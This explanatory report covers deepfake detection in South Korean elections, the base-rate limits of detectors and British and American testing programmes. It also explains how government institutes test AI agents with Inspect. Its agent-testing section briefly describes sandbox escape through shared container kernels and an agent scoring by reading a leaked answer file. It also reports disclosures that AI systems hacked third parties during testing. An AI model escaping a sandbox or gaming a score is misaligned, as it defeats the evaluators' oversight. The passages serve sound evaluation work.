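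Ahn's account of the announcement includes no false alarm rate, no description of the test clips and no result from an outside tester. Without these, readers can't compare the model with other detectors or work out how it would perform if it screened thousands of mostly authentic posts. NIST's published tests of MediFor, though old, are much more informative. Human monitors also remove the easiest fakes before the software checks anything, so the commission should expect the model to do worse in use than in testing unless the ministry tested it on similarly difficult clips.

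### From 388 deletion requests to more than 10,000

The commission requested the deletion of 388 deepfake posts during the 2024 general election and 10,510 during the 2025 presidential election. The latest count available for 2026, from Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*, is 10,319 requests by 27 May, a week before the vote. The commission had made 1,487 of those requests in the previous seven days, and at that pace the total would have reached about 11,800 by election day.

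Several changes besides Aegis could have contributed to the 27-fold increase between 2024 and 2025. The ban took effect on 29 January 2024, so it covered only the last 72 days before that year's election. Generators improved and became easier to use. The commission also assigned about 500 of its own people to search for deepfakes in 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election... National Election Commission Deploys Large-scale Surveillance Personnel*. More fakes, more searching and better recognition would all raise the number, and no breakdown separates their effects.

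The ministry claimed in July 2025 that its model had contributed to the detection and deletion of more than 10,000 illegal posts during the presidential election, which is nearly all of the year's deletion requests. This claim is hard to reconcile with a procedure in which people first pick out whatever they can recognise by eye, unless "contributed" means only that the commission had the model available.

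The model's forensic work is better documented, but much smaller in scale. In May and June 2025, the forensic service used the model to analyse 60 pieces of evidence in 15 cases, at the request of police and other investigators. Thirteen cases concerned presidential candidates and two were digital sex crimes. A year earlier, police had not trusted their own software enough to use its output as direct evidence. The ministry said technical limits had previously ruled out official forensic analysis of deepfakes, and that the new model made it possible. If so, the detector's clearest addition to the ban was that the forensic service could now help investigators show that a particular file was a deepfake.

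That ability is also useful outside elections. The Korea Communications Standards Commission, which reviews online content, counted 23,107 requests for corrective action over sexual deepfakes in 2024, up from 3,574 in 2022. After the 2026 vote, the ministry agreed with two other government bodies to use its model against sexual deepfakes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Use 'AI Deepfake Analysis Model' to Respond to Sexual Crimes* (2026).

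### Monitors, police and a power to request deletion

Much of the enforcement system is older than the detector. In the 2024 election, before Aegis existed, the commission made about 73,000 deletion requests for illegal online campaigning of every kind, according to Asia Business Daily's *Illegal Election Campaigns Rampant Online... Election Commission Requests Deletion of 73,000 Cases*. The commission already had people searching for illegal posts, a legal power to request their removal, and contacts at the platforms.

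Deepfakes were a small part of this work. Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Jung Heeyong* reports the commission's figures for the four national elections from 2022 to 2025, which Jung, a People Power Party lawmaker, obtained. The commission detected 251,379 illegal posts, of which 10,898, about 4 percent, involved deepfakes. A deepfake detector would not help with the about 176,000 posts that broke the rules on publishing opinion polls.

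People also do most of the searching for deepfakes, and Aegis can assess a clip only after someone has found it and passed it on. Since December 2025 the commission has had a 440-member team for false information and defamation, which covers ordinary lies as well as deepfakes.

Few cases go beyond a deletion request. By 20 May 2026, the commission had made 8,832 requests, filed two criminal complaints, asked for one investigation and issued 32 warnings, which is about one formal step for every 250 requests. The police can also pursue cases that the commission did not refer to them. By election day they had identified 51 suspects in 32 deepfake cases, out of 4,191 election-crime suspects overall, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Deepfakes to Assault*. Sixteen of the deepfake cases involved manipulated video, 15 images and one a voice.

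One of the commission's complaints concerned Park Seong-jin, who wanted to be mayor of a district in Ulsan and posted a fake news report that *Time* magazine had chosen him to lead it. AI had generated the newsreader's face and voice. But an official could have disproved the story by checking with the magazine, regardless of a detector's result. The commission filed its complaint on 9 February for spreading false information with a deepfake, almost a month before the 90-day ban began on 5 March. Park withdrew two weeks later.

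Korea JoongAng Daily called this the first report to police since the Assembly added the deepfake provisions. That seems to be wrong, or to refer only to the 2026 campaign, since OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025) records action against three people during the 2025 presidential race.

In other cases, the main dispute is over who made the fake. During the 2026 race for governor of South Gyeongsang, a candidate's campaign was accused of making and spreading deepfakes to defame an opponent, and public officials also came under suspicion, according to OECD's *AI Deepfake Videos Used for Election Misinformation* (2026). Aegis might establish that AI made the videos, but investigators would still need accounts, messages or witnesses to connect the videos to the campaign.

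### Posts that stay up and chats that nobody sees

A deletion request has little effect if the platform is slow to act on it. In the figures that Jung Heeyong obtained, which cover all illegal election posts and not just deepfakes, Korean platforms took an average of 3.5 days to delete a post after a request, while foreign platforms took 13.6 days. The official campaign in 2026 lasted 13 days, so at the average pace, a post that the commission reported to a foreign platform on the first day would still have been online when polling stations opened.

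The average can be misleading, because a few posts that took months to come down would raise it a lot. But 11,105 posts were still online when Jung Heeyong released the figures, some nearly four years after the commission had found them. Facebook and Instagram accounted for 8,338 of these. About a tenth of the reported posts on those two platforms and on X remained up, as did 7 percent of those on YouTube.

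A faster detector would do little about this. Even the 2024 police software could analyze a video in minutes, so removal accounts for far more of the delay than analysis. Before the 2026 vote, the communications regulator set up a joint body with platform companies to speed up deletions, DigitalToday reported, but it relied on the companies to regulate themselves voluntarily. Jung Heeyong wants a law making global platforms comply more strictly with Korean election law.

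The commission may never see deepfakes shared in closed chats. An official told Korea JoongAng Daily that staff had difficulty identifying material in group chats on messaging apps such as KakaoTalk. Members can report a deepfake, but those who like its message have little reason to. The deletion figures therefore cover only what monitors could find, and they could fall in a future election just because people moved their fakes to private chats.

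### When the detector is right and the clip is harmless

Election officials often hear from people asking why the commission is interfering with posts they made as fans of a candidate. Some politicians also object to the policing of AI material that supporters create voluntarily.

These complaints are about the ban more than the detector. If a supporter uses AI to make a realistic video of a candidate greeting shoppers, and Aegis flags it, the detector has worked correctly. A more accurate detector would flag more such videos. In May 2026, thousands of people saw an AI-generated picture of a man, seen from behind, resembling the parliamentary candidate Cho Kuk and carrying shopping bags through a market. Cho's campaign said it had not made the picture. The picture was not defamatory, but the ban could still apply if its creator wanted to help Cho win.

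In a constitutional complaint filed in October 2025, Open Net objects that the ban covers satire, truthful reconstructions of real events and deepfakes that the person shown has agreed to. It argues that the existing offence of publicising false information is enough to deal with harmful deepfakes. Park's case gives that argument some support, since the commission was able to act against him before the ban began.

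The main argument for the ban is that proving a statement false can take longer than a campaign lasts, whereas the commission can act under Article 82-8 once it has established that a realistic campaign clip was made with AI. A reliable detector speeds up that step, but it doesn't distinguish malicious fakes from friendly ones. The commission has also interpreted the law broadly. At a meeting with Korean internet companies in April 2025, it said that even a slight possibility of misleading voters was enough to violate the law, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. This gives companies good reason to delete doubtful posts.

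Someone who thinks the commission is wrong can go to court, but may wait a long time. Two days before the 2020 general election, the regional commission in Daejeon told the operator of a women's online forum to remove three posts, saying they insulted one sex in connection with the election. None was a deepfake, and one criticised a news report for singling out the criminal records of two female candidates. In December 2025, more than five and a half years after the election, the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) found that none of the posts had broken the provision against such insults and sent the case back to the lower court.

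## How far can a detector be trusted outside the laboratory?

The Korean election commission runs its software on clips that a monitor has already found suspicious. If officials ran the same software on everything posted on a platform in a day, most of its flags would probably be wrong, even if it worked as well as before. This is because the base rate, the share of fakes among the items a detector examines, would be much lower.

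### What a flag is worth

South Korea's interior ministry said its 2026 model is right 92 percent of the time, but gave no separate figures for fakes and authentic clips. If the model is equally accurate on both, it catches 92 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 8 percent of authentic clips.

Suppose the detector screens 100,000 posts, of which 1 percent are fake. It catches 920 of the 1,000 fakes, but it also wrongly flags 8 percent of the 99,000 authentic posts, which is 7,920. Of the 8,840 flagged posts, only 920, or about 10 percent, are fake.

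Casework is different because someone has already selected the clips. Suppose half of 1,000 clips in police files are fake. The detector flags 460 of the 500 fakes and 40 of the 500 authentic clips, so 92 percent of its flags are right.

Whatever the base rate, a flag multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by the correct detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. Here that is 92 divided by 8, or 11.5, so odds of 1 to 99 become roughly 1 to 9, and even odds become 11.5 to 1.

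Unequal error rates greatly change the result. The three hypothetical detectors below would all score 92 percent on a test with equal numbers of fake and authentic clips.

| Correct detection rate | False alarm rate | Flags that are right, 1% fakes | Flags that are right, 50% fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 15% | 6% | 87% |
| 92% | 8% | 10% | 92% |
| 85% | 1% | 46% | 99% |

For screening, it is therefore worth missing some fakes to reduce false alarms. If 1 percent of posts are fake, a detector that catches 92 percent of them must keep its false alarm rate to about 0.9 percent for half of its flags to be right. No entry in the 2025 video contest sponsored by the Digital Safety Research Institute was usable at false alarm rates that low. Fakes may also be rarer than 1 percent. If one post in 1,000 is fake, a detector that catches 92 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 8 percent of real posts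 is right in only about one flag in 88.

### Fakes that people actually met

All of this assumes that the detector performs as well in use as it did in testing, which it usually doesn't.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from material already in circulation. Users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection service first used by journalists and fact-checkers, sent in items they suspected, and the researchers added posts that X users had flagged. The collection holds 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. Seven people labelled the items by tracing originals and looking for signs of AI, and left out any they could not label with confidence.

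Deepfake-Eval-2024 tested nine leading open-source detectors, three each for images, audio and video. Most had been close to perfect on the tests their developers chose. One audio detector's AUC, a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and the best video detector's fell from 0.96 to 0.63. On average, AUC dropped by 45 percent for images and 48 percent for audio. The paper gives 50 percent for video, although the figures in its table work out at about 41 percent.

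Commercial products did better. The researchers tested 22 models from seven companies, none of them trained on the data, and the best reached 78 percent accuracy on video, 82 percent on images and 89 percent on audio. The audio figure overstates accuracy, because when sources could not settle whether a recording was fake, the team labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed.

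The best image product caught only 71 percent of the fakes, but 99 percent of its flags were right. Its scores imply that about six in ten of the test images were fake. On a stream where only 1 percent of images are fake, roughly 40 percent of its flags would be right.

People tended to send TrueMedia.org items they could not judge themselves, so an average fake would probably be easier to catch. But the Korean commission's monitors remove the easy fakes first, so a test on hard items is the relevant one for the commission.

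### Why the scores fall

A detector learns the traces left by the generators in its training data, and a new generator may leave different ones. Two of the video detectors that Chandra and colleagues tested were on average 21 percent less accurate on clips that seemed to come from diffusion models. After the researchers retrained them on part of the new collection, the gap shrank to about 5 percent.

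Retraining can greatly improve a detector with modest resources. In the original test, one simple image detector labeled every picture fake after it was retrained. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines For In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, chose the training settings more carefully and got 81 percent accuracy from the same approach, one point below the best commercial product. A government laboratory could probably do the same if it had a steady supply of recent fakes.

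*Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested detectors on political deepfakes from social media and found that those from DARPA's SemaFor programme scored substantially below academic ones. Neither group was good enough. The paper's explanation is that the academic detectors had learned from newer fakes, while SemaFor's may not have been updated since the programme ended.

Compression can also make detectors less accurate. Platforms usually compress uploaded pictures by discarding fine detail that viewers won't miss, but that detail contains many of the traces that detectors look for. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) generated more than 500,000 deepfake images and found that fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 0.60. They also found that ordinary JPEG compression or an image-enhancement filter could lower the scores significantly.

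Many video detectors are less accurate on partial edits because they assume that a fake is fake throughout and that the manipulation is in the face. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, accuracy was 31 percent lower on videos that mixed real and fake faces, and 17 percent lower on videos where someone had altered an object, a body or the setting. Retraining narrowed the first gap to 17 percent but widened the second to 35 percent, presumably because the detectors improved mostly on ordinary face fakes.

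Training data also leaves out some languages and kinds of people. Even after retraining, the audio detectors were 7 percent less accurate on speech in languages other than English. CSIRO's *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors* gives the example of a detector trained on celebrity faces that did significantly worse on other faces. This is a concern for election officials because few district council candidates are celebrities.

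Some weaknesses are easy to exploit. Anyone can add background music to a recording, and such music lowered the audio detectors' accuracy by 18 percent and made them miss many more fakes.

Authentic pictures have changed too. The Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* notes that iPhone features such as Portrait Mode and Night mode use AI to improve photographs, as do similar features on Android phones. A detector that reacts to any trace of AI processing could wrongly flag an ordinary phone photo.

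### Six free tools and one investigator

Local police officers and journalists often have only free online tools. *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) tested six such tools with two investigators who had analysed images professionally for law enforcement.

Three of the tools are forensic platforms. They show maps of noise, compression and duplicated regions, which an investigator has to interpret because the platforms give no verdict. The other three are AI classifiers that return "real" or "fake" with a confidence score. The investigators used the platforms on 100 images, 63 of them fake, and the classifiers on another 150, 90 of them fake. Before the classifiers ran, one investigator judged the 150 images by eye, using only the zoom function and without knowing which were fake.

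| | Type | Correct detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InVID & WeVerify | Forensic platform | 87% | 62% |
| FotoForensics | Forensic platform | 84% | 43% |
| Forensically | Forensic platform | 83% | 30% |
| FaceOnLive | AI classifier | 70% | 8% |
| Bitmind | AI classifier | 52% | 8% |
| DecopyAI | AI classifier | 48% | 7% |
| Investigator by eye | Person | 94% | 7% |

The two groups of tools analyzed different images, so small differences between their results mean little, but large ones are hard to dismiss. The forensic platforms led investigators to suspect many genuine pictures, including one with a vivid object against a contrasting background. The classifiers rarely made that mistake but missed 30 to 52 percent of the fakes.

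All three classifiers missed all ten images from HeyGen, a commercial service that generates talking avatars. Ten is a small sample, but a detector that could catch half of HeyGen's output would miss ten in a row only about once in a thousand tries. Confidence scores could stay high when a classifier was wrong, so they were of little use for spotting errors.

The investigator's result is impressive, but it comes from one experienced person and 150 still images. The same error rates would also produce mostly false alarms where fakes are rare. If someone with those error rates reviewed 100,000 posts, 1 percent of them fake, only about 12 percent of the posts they flagged would actually be fake.

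Combining the investigator's judgement with a classifier's is more promising. When the two agreed, they were right 97 percent of the time. They disagreed on 23 to 36 percent of the images, depending on the classifier, and the investigator was right in at least 83 percent of those cases.

### Ranking clips for people to check

Defenders of imperfect detectors reasonably reply to the base-rate calculation that people can check flagged posts before deleting any. The 8,840 flagged posts in the example contain 92 percent of the fakes. At one minute per post, checking only those takes about 147 hours, compared with 1,667 for all the posts.

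Suppose an investigator as good as the one in the Rettinger study checks the flagged posts, and the investigator's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. The investigator correctly confirms about 865 fakes and wrongly confirms about 554 authentic posts, so 61 percent of the confirmed posts are fake. That is much better than 10 percent, but still a poor basis for deleting them all. Separating the remaining authentic posts from the fakes requires a further check, such as finding the original recording, and the Korean commission's third stage allows for one.

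The sum depends on a skilled reviewer, and most people lack that skill. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), which reviews nine studies of fake faces, reports that untrained participants often performed near chance on high-quality examples.

The same may be happening with video. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), 20 students trained on the task judged 17,850 real and generated clips, with three people checking each one. They recognised 69 percent of the fakes from open-source generators but only 53 percent of those from companies that keep their models private. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), people outperformed automated detectors on short videos. They were right 99 percent of the time when they called a clip fake, but they caught only 71 percent of the fakes. An agency that relies on human review would benefit from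 testing its reviewers as carefully as its software.

A ranking also keeps reviewers from seeing the fakes that the detector misses. If the detector gives every HeyGen clip a low score, those clips go to the bottom of the ranking, where no reviewer looks. Regularly checking a random sample of unflagged posts would help to expose such a gap, though this takes some tedious work.

Britain's Electoral Commission may have found a suitable use for an imperfect detector. Ball (2026) reports in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* that the regulator wants to notify candidates of significant deepfakes within three hours of the clips appearing on social media. A candidate usually knows at once whether she made the speech in a clip, so she can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, though she could also deny a real recording.

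### The price of each mistake

A fake that a detector misses can cause harm within hours. The Electoral Commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, pointed to a video from Ireland's 2025 presidential election that appeared to show Catherine Connolly withdrawing and the election being called off. It urged her supporters not to vote. She won anyway, but a similar fake in a close race could change the result. A detector that misses such a clip may even make it more convincing, if people take the absence of a flag as proof that it is real.

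A false alarm can suppress authentic content. In the screening example, deleting every flagged post would remove 920 fakes and 7,920 authentic posts, or nearly nine authentic posts for each fake. This is justified only if leaving a fake online is at least about nine times as bad as deleting an authentic post. That could be true of a video that tells people not to vote, but it is hard to believe of an average fake.

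Some authentic recordings matter far more than an average post. If a state detector flags a genuine recording of a minister asking for a bribe, the minister can cite an official finding that it is fake, and the person who made the recording has to prove otherwise. The public may be ready to believe the minister. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people tried to tell real speech from the output of 138 speech generators and similar systems. They judged real speech less accurately than most categories of fake, so many of their mistakes were calling a real voice fake.

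One threshold cannot suit all these uses. An agency can warn a candidate on weak evidence, because she can correct a mistaken warning. The agency needs much stronger evidence to delete a post, and stronger evidence still to help convict someone.

### What a court needs to know

The Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* guides American federal judges on whether to admit scientific evidence. They consider whether anyone has tested the method and other experts have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards govern its use and how widely the field accepts it. A classifier would be hard to defend on several of these points if its maker kept its design and training data secret.

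The error rate is harder to supply than it looks. A court needs the rate for material like the clip in dispute, which may be a compressed phone video in Korean with music behind it. A detector's average error rate on clean studio portraits would be a poor guide to its error rate on such video.

If the 92 percent detector flags a clip, an expert can tell the jury that the detector flags fakes 11.5 times as often as authentic clips. The jury can then weigh that with the other evidence, such as where the file came from and who had a motive to forge it. It would be wrong to tell the jury that the clip is 92 percent likely to be fake, because that is true only when half of all such clips are fake.

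*Deepfakes A Human Challenge*, a report by the consultancy PA Knowledge for Britain's Home Office, the interior ministry, reaches a similar view. It says no tool will ever give "a single definitive ruling" on whether digital media is authentic, because the techniques for making fakes keep advancing too. In the conference version of their paper, Rettinger and colleagues conclude that the free tools are useful for early sorting but should not stand alone as evidence. They recommend using several tools, documenting the human review and escalating any case where the reviewer and the software disagree. Their longer paper also advises investigators to treat a result as valid only for the date it was produced, because the vendor may later update the model.

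Although the forensic platforms raise many false alarms, they have one advantage in court over detectors that give only a score. An investigator can show the court the noise map and explain why part of it looks suspicious, and the other side's expert can dispute that explanation.

### Testing detectors instead of building them

A state that doubts vendors' figures can test their detectors instead of building its own. Chandra and colleagues had to leave the companies' names out of their results because of contracts, so a police force that reads the paper learns that one product scored 82 percent on images but not which one to buy. A government could require vendors to let it publish their named scores if they want to take part in the tests, or to sell to the public sector.

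Britain began this kind of work with a Deepfake Detection Challenge in 2024 and held a larger one in January 2026. CREST's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge* describes two parts, a benchmark test and a live event built around scenarios. The live event ran for four days at Microsoft's London offices. According to Biometric Update's *New UK deepfake detection testing framework, challenge aim to meet crisis head-on*, sixteen teams faced five scenarios, each with its own specially prepared data, which the organisers released at different times.

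The teams had to sort audio and video into real, fake and partially manipulated. According to the UK Government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, the scenarios covered election security, identifying victims, organised crime, impersonation and forged documents. Some of these choices address known weaknesses of laboratory tests. Entrants cannot have trained on data made for the event, and the "partially manipulated" category covers edits that many detectors miss. But a live contest measures a team of specialists and its software together, so a good result wouldn't show how well the software would work for a police officer doing routine work.

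In February 2026 the government announced a more lasting project, a "deepfake detection evaluation framework". The Home Office runs it with other departments and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. They plan to test leading detectors against problems such as fraud, impersonation and sexual images made without consent, and find out where they fail. The UK Government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* says the results will "set new standards for industry" once the work is complete.

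Like NIST's tests for MediFor, the framework could become a precondition for regulation. It could also help the market. *Deepfake detection technology* (2026), a study commissioned by DSIT, describes the technology as still at an early stage. CEPIC's summary, *Deepfake detection in the UK*, lists the lack of standardised testing and low public trust among the reasons few organisations have adopted detectors.

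Testing detectors is cheaper than building them in one respect, because vendors pay to keep their own products current. The tester still has to collect new fakes constantly, or the test will go out of date as a detector would. It also has to keep the test data secret from both vendors and forgers, since forgers could use it to find out what gets past detectors. The US Department of Homeland Security has taken on a similar task in a narrower field. Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, reports that the department is adding deepfakes and AI-generated documents to its tests of remote identity verification systems.

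The British framework is still unproven. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published any scores from it or from the 2026 challenge. When the framework was new, The Register's *UK's 'world-first' deepfake detection framework unlikely to stop the fakes, says expert* reported that the Home Office had not answered a question about its timetable. The expert, Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the security company ImmuniWeb, doubted that better detection would change much. He argued that reputable sites will probably remove a suspected fake without scientific proof, while clandestine ones will ignore the proof, so he wanted legislation as well as voluntary codes.

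His argument leaves out platforms between the reputable and the clandestine, which would not act on suspicion alone but would respond to an official finding. It also leaves out the people whom a false accusation would hurt. A well-tested detector gives them some protection.

*Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that the British government turned down calls in the House of Lords to ban these deepfakes because there was no "reliable" way to tell what is real online. South Korea enforces its ban with imperfect software. But the British objection has force for convincing clips, because as fakes improve, so does the risk that a ban punishes somebody for posting a genuine video.

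## How do government institutes' tools for testing AI models work?

A general-purpose AI model can write code, explain chemistry and operate a computer, whereas a deepfake detector has a single job. Testers of a general-purpose model therefore first have to choose the tasks, how much help the model gets and what counts as success. Britain's AISI built its testing software, Inspect, so that researchers could make these choices in a standard way and repeat each other's tests.

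AISI developed Inspect with the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI for public services. AISI released the software in May 2024 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code. Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024) describes Inspect as the first government-backed tool of its kind.

### One question, from prompt to log

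An Inspect evaluation has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is usually a table in which each row pairs a prompt with the right answer or with instructions for grading. *Inspect*, UK AISI's documentation for the software, includes a small example based on the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs. In one row, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to work out where Hannah will look for it. The right answer is "pantry", because she moved it herself.

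The solver is the procedure for getting an answer out of the model. A basic solver sends the prompt and collects the reply. The solver in the Hannah example tells the model to reason step by step, collects an answer, then has the model criticise that answer and improve it. A researcher can drop one of these steps and run the test again to see how much that step helped.

The scorer compares the model's final answer with the correct one. Matching the text works well when the answer is a number, but a model might reply that Hannah will look "where she last put it", which is correct but doesn't contain the word "pantry". The example therefore uses a second language model to grade the answers. This saves people a lot of marking, but the grader can make mistakes, so a careful tester marks some of the answers by hand to check its grading.

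Inspect saves all of this in a log, which a researcher can read answer by answer. To run the same test on another company's model, the researcher changes the model's name in the command. A shared tool at least lets two institutes run the same test. If each wrote its own prompts and scoring rules, they could get different results from the same model and not know why.

### Letting the model act

Governments also want to know what a model can do as an agent, meaning it pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. OECD's *Inspect*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, lists tools that Inspect can give an agent to run commands and Python code, edit text, search and browse the web, and operate a computer.

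Suppose AISI wants to know whether a model can break into a badly configured server. The dataset needs only one row. Its prompt gives the server's address and asks for the contents of a secret file, and the right answer is a long random string that the researchers put in that file. The solver is now a loop in which the model proposes a command and Inspect runs it and returns the output, until the model submits an answer or reaches a step limit. The scorer checks whether the submitted string matches.

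Nobody could guess the string, so a match is good evidence that the agent found it. But the agent may not have broken into the server. If a researcher accidentally left a copy in a set-up file, the agent could have read it there. The score would be the same either way, so a reviewer would have to read the log to find out which happened.

The commands run inside a sandbox. Inspect can build one with Docker, which separates programs into containers on one machine, or Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. It can also use Proxmox, which can run complete virtual machines. Containers share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core could let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so it is harder to escape from but slower to start. Researchers can also set rules for approving an agent's commands before they run.

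*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) illustrates why AI systems need to be isolated during testing. Jake Taylor, who set up the American testing centre at NIST and now runs an AI company, points to disclosures in the summer of 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked third parties during testing. But an agent without internet access can't look up a manual or download a program, so it may do worse in a strictly isolated sandbox than it would for a real attacker.

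### Three successes in ten attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent may break into the server on one attempt and fail on the next. If it succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its success rate is 0.30 and the standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 10), or about 0.14. The standard error estimates how much a rate measured over ten attempts typically differs from the rate over a very large number of attempts.

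Ten attempts therefore give only a rough estimate, and a true success rate anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent would be reasonably consistent with the result. If a second model succeeded 5 times out of 10, that wouldn't establish that it was better, because the gap of 0.20 is smaller than its standard error of 0.21. Halving the standard error takes four times as many attempts, so the tester would need 40 to reduce it from 0.14 to 0.07.

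The meaning of the 30 percent also depends on how many attempts the user gets. The figures below assume that 30 percent is the true rate and that one attempt doesn't affect the next.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Chance that every attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 3% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 97% | Less than 0.001% |

The middle column applies to an attacker who needs to get in only once, although real attackers may alert the server's owner with their first failure. The last column matters to someone who wants to rely on a model at work. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a private company's test of how models interpret scientific images, gives a model each of 161 tasks three times. The leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 tasks, for a score of 64 percent. The models solved similar numbers of tasks at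 least once, but the top scorers were far more consistent, so a test with one attempt per task would have shown much less about how they differ.

The conditions of the test can change the result as much as chance does. Imagine that the log explains the seven failures against the server:

- In one attempt, the sandbox crashed before the agent had done anything.
- In two, the agent had found the way in but ran out of steps.
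- In one, it refused to attack the server.
- In three, it pursued ideas that could not have worked.

Leaving out the crash makes the result 3 of 9, or 33 percent. If a higher step limit would have turned the next two failures into successes, the result becomes 5 of 9. If switching off the model's safeguards would have done the same for the refusal, it becomes 6 of 9, or 67 percent, with the same underlying model. A better prompt, such as one telling the agent to list the server's open services first, might also have helped it succeed at some of the remaining three. If the tester hadn't let the agent run commands, it would have scored zero.

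More tool use does not always help. In the image test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60 percent to GPT-6.1 Sol's 59 percent.

A test on a single server also provides little evidence about other servers. Suppose a test has five tasks, and an agent given ten attempts at each always solves two of them and never solves the other three. It has succeeded in 20 of 50 attempts, or 40 percent, and further attempts at the same tasks would hardly change that. But as an estimate of the agent's success rate at break-ins in general, 40 percent has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, because the test samples only five tasks. In statistical guidance that Executive Gov covered in February 2026, NIST distinguished "benchmark accuracy" on the tasks in the test from "generalized accuracy" on the wider class of tasks they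 are supposed to represent, and the two need different calculations.

### Five layers of infrastructure

A test with one server and ten attempts will run on a laptop. A serious test might give 4 models 10 attempts at each of 50 tasks, which makes 2,000 runs. If every run needs a server and a separate machine for the agent to work from, the testers have to create, connect and delete 4,000 machines. They must also keep the runs apart, so that one agent can't find files another has left behind, and restart any runs that crash without counting them as failures.

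UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes the engineering behind model testing as mostly invisible and rarely documented, so every new testing team rebuilds the same things. The playbook is a guide to the methods and systems AISI has developed, and it divides them into five layers.

| Layer | What it provides | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | A framework for repeatable tests, including tests of agents | Two teams get different scores and cannot find out why |
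| Isolate | Containment that matches the risk of the test | An agent attacks a real computer |
| Connect | A controlled link between researchers and the companies that supply models | A faulty script spends the month's budget overnight, and nobody knows who ran it |
| Run | The machines, data and computing power that researchers work with | Each researcher builds a separate system that only they understand |
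| Scale | Supercomputer-scale capacity for running the largest open-weight models | The institute cannot host those models itself |

The Scale layer has a further advantage for sensitive work. An institute that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep its test prompts private instead of sending them through a company's servers.

Building this infrastructure for agent tests is harder than writing the questions. One good engineer can write the task about the secret file in an afternoon, but it takes a team to build the systems for 2,000 runs and keep them working as models and cloud services change. Questions can also be expensive in a field like chemistry, where only specialists can write and check them.

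The Playbook links to AISI's code where it is open, and otherwise explains the approach. AISI suggests that organisations use the Playbook as a model for "building their own AISI". This is a little optimistic, because a government that follows it still has to hire engineers, pay for computers and persuade companies to provide unreleased models.

### Who uses Inspect

More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's main code. A companion collection has over 200 ready-made evaluations covering coding, reasoning, knowledge, behaviour and agent tasks. Most are open benchmarks, which are public, standardised tests that can be run on different models. A model's training data may include the public questions, so these tests are better for comparing methods than for deciding whether an unreleased model is dangerous.

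AISI's best evidence of Inspect's value is that other specialist testers rely on it. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, tried Inspect for three months and then retired its own software. Apollo said some of Inspect's features, including secure sandboxes for agents, would have taken it months to build. METR, an American non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks, contributes code to Inspect and has built its own open-source platform on top of it.

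AISI chose these examples for its own announcement, but switching software takes a lot of work, so Apollo's decision to do it is stronger evidence of the tool's usefulness than praise would be. If several organisations use the same scorer, a mistake in it could affect results at all of them, and their agreement could mistakenly look like confirmation. Because the code is open, somebody is more likely to find the mistake.

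AISI says other government institutions have also adopted Inspect and its sandboxing tools, but it does not name them, so it is unclear how much the institutes in Japan, Singapore and South Korea reuse of these tools. Singapore has its own toolkit, Project Moonshot, which its technology regulator released as open source in the same month as Inspect.

Companies could use the same software to show that they comply with the law. Interoperable Europe suggested in 2024 that open tools like Inspect could help developers meet the testing requirements of the EU's AI Act. Britain built Inspect partly to avoid regulating too early, but using it this way would make the EU's regulation easier to apply.

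### Keeping the questions secret

Bennet (2026), in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, reports that NIST announced a newer testing programme, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. Companies and researchers can volunteer their models, and NIST compares them on data it withholds from the participants, as in its tests of DARPA's detectors. Owners of useful data can volunteer it for new tests.

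NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division leads the programme, which has four planned phases. One of its stated aims is to speed up innovation. The first phase has three image-analysis tasks, drawn from quantum science, genomics and public safety, and NIST is accepting very few outside models and tests while it works out the procedures. Developers have a reason to volunteer because they could use a good result to attract customers, but the first tasks aren't designed to find dangerous abilities.

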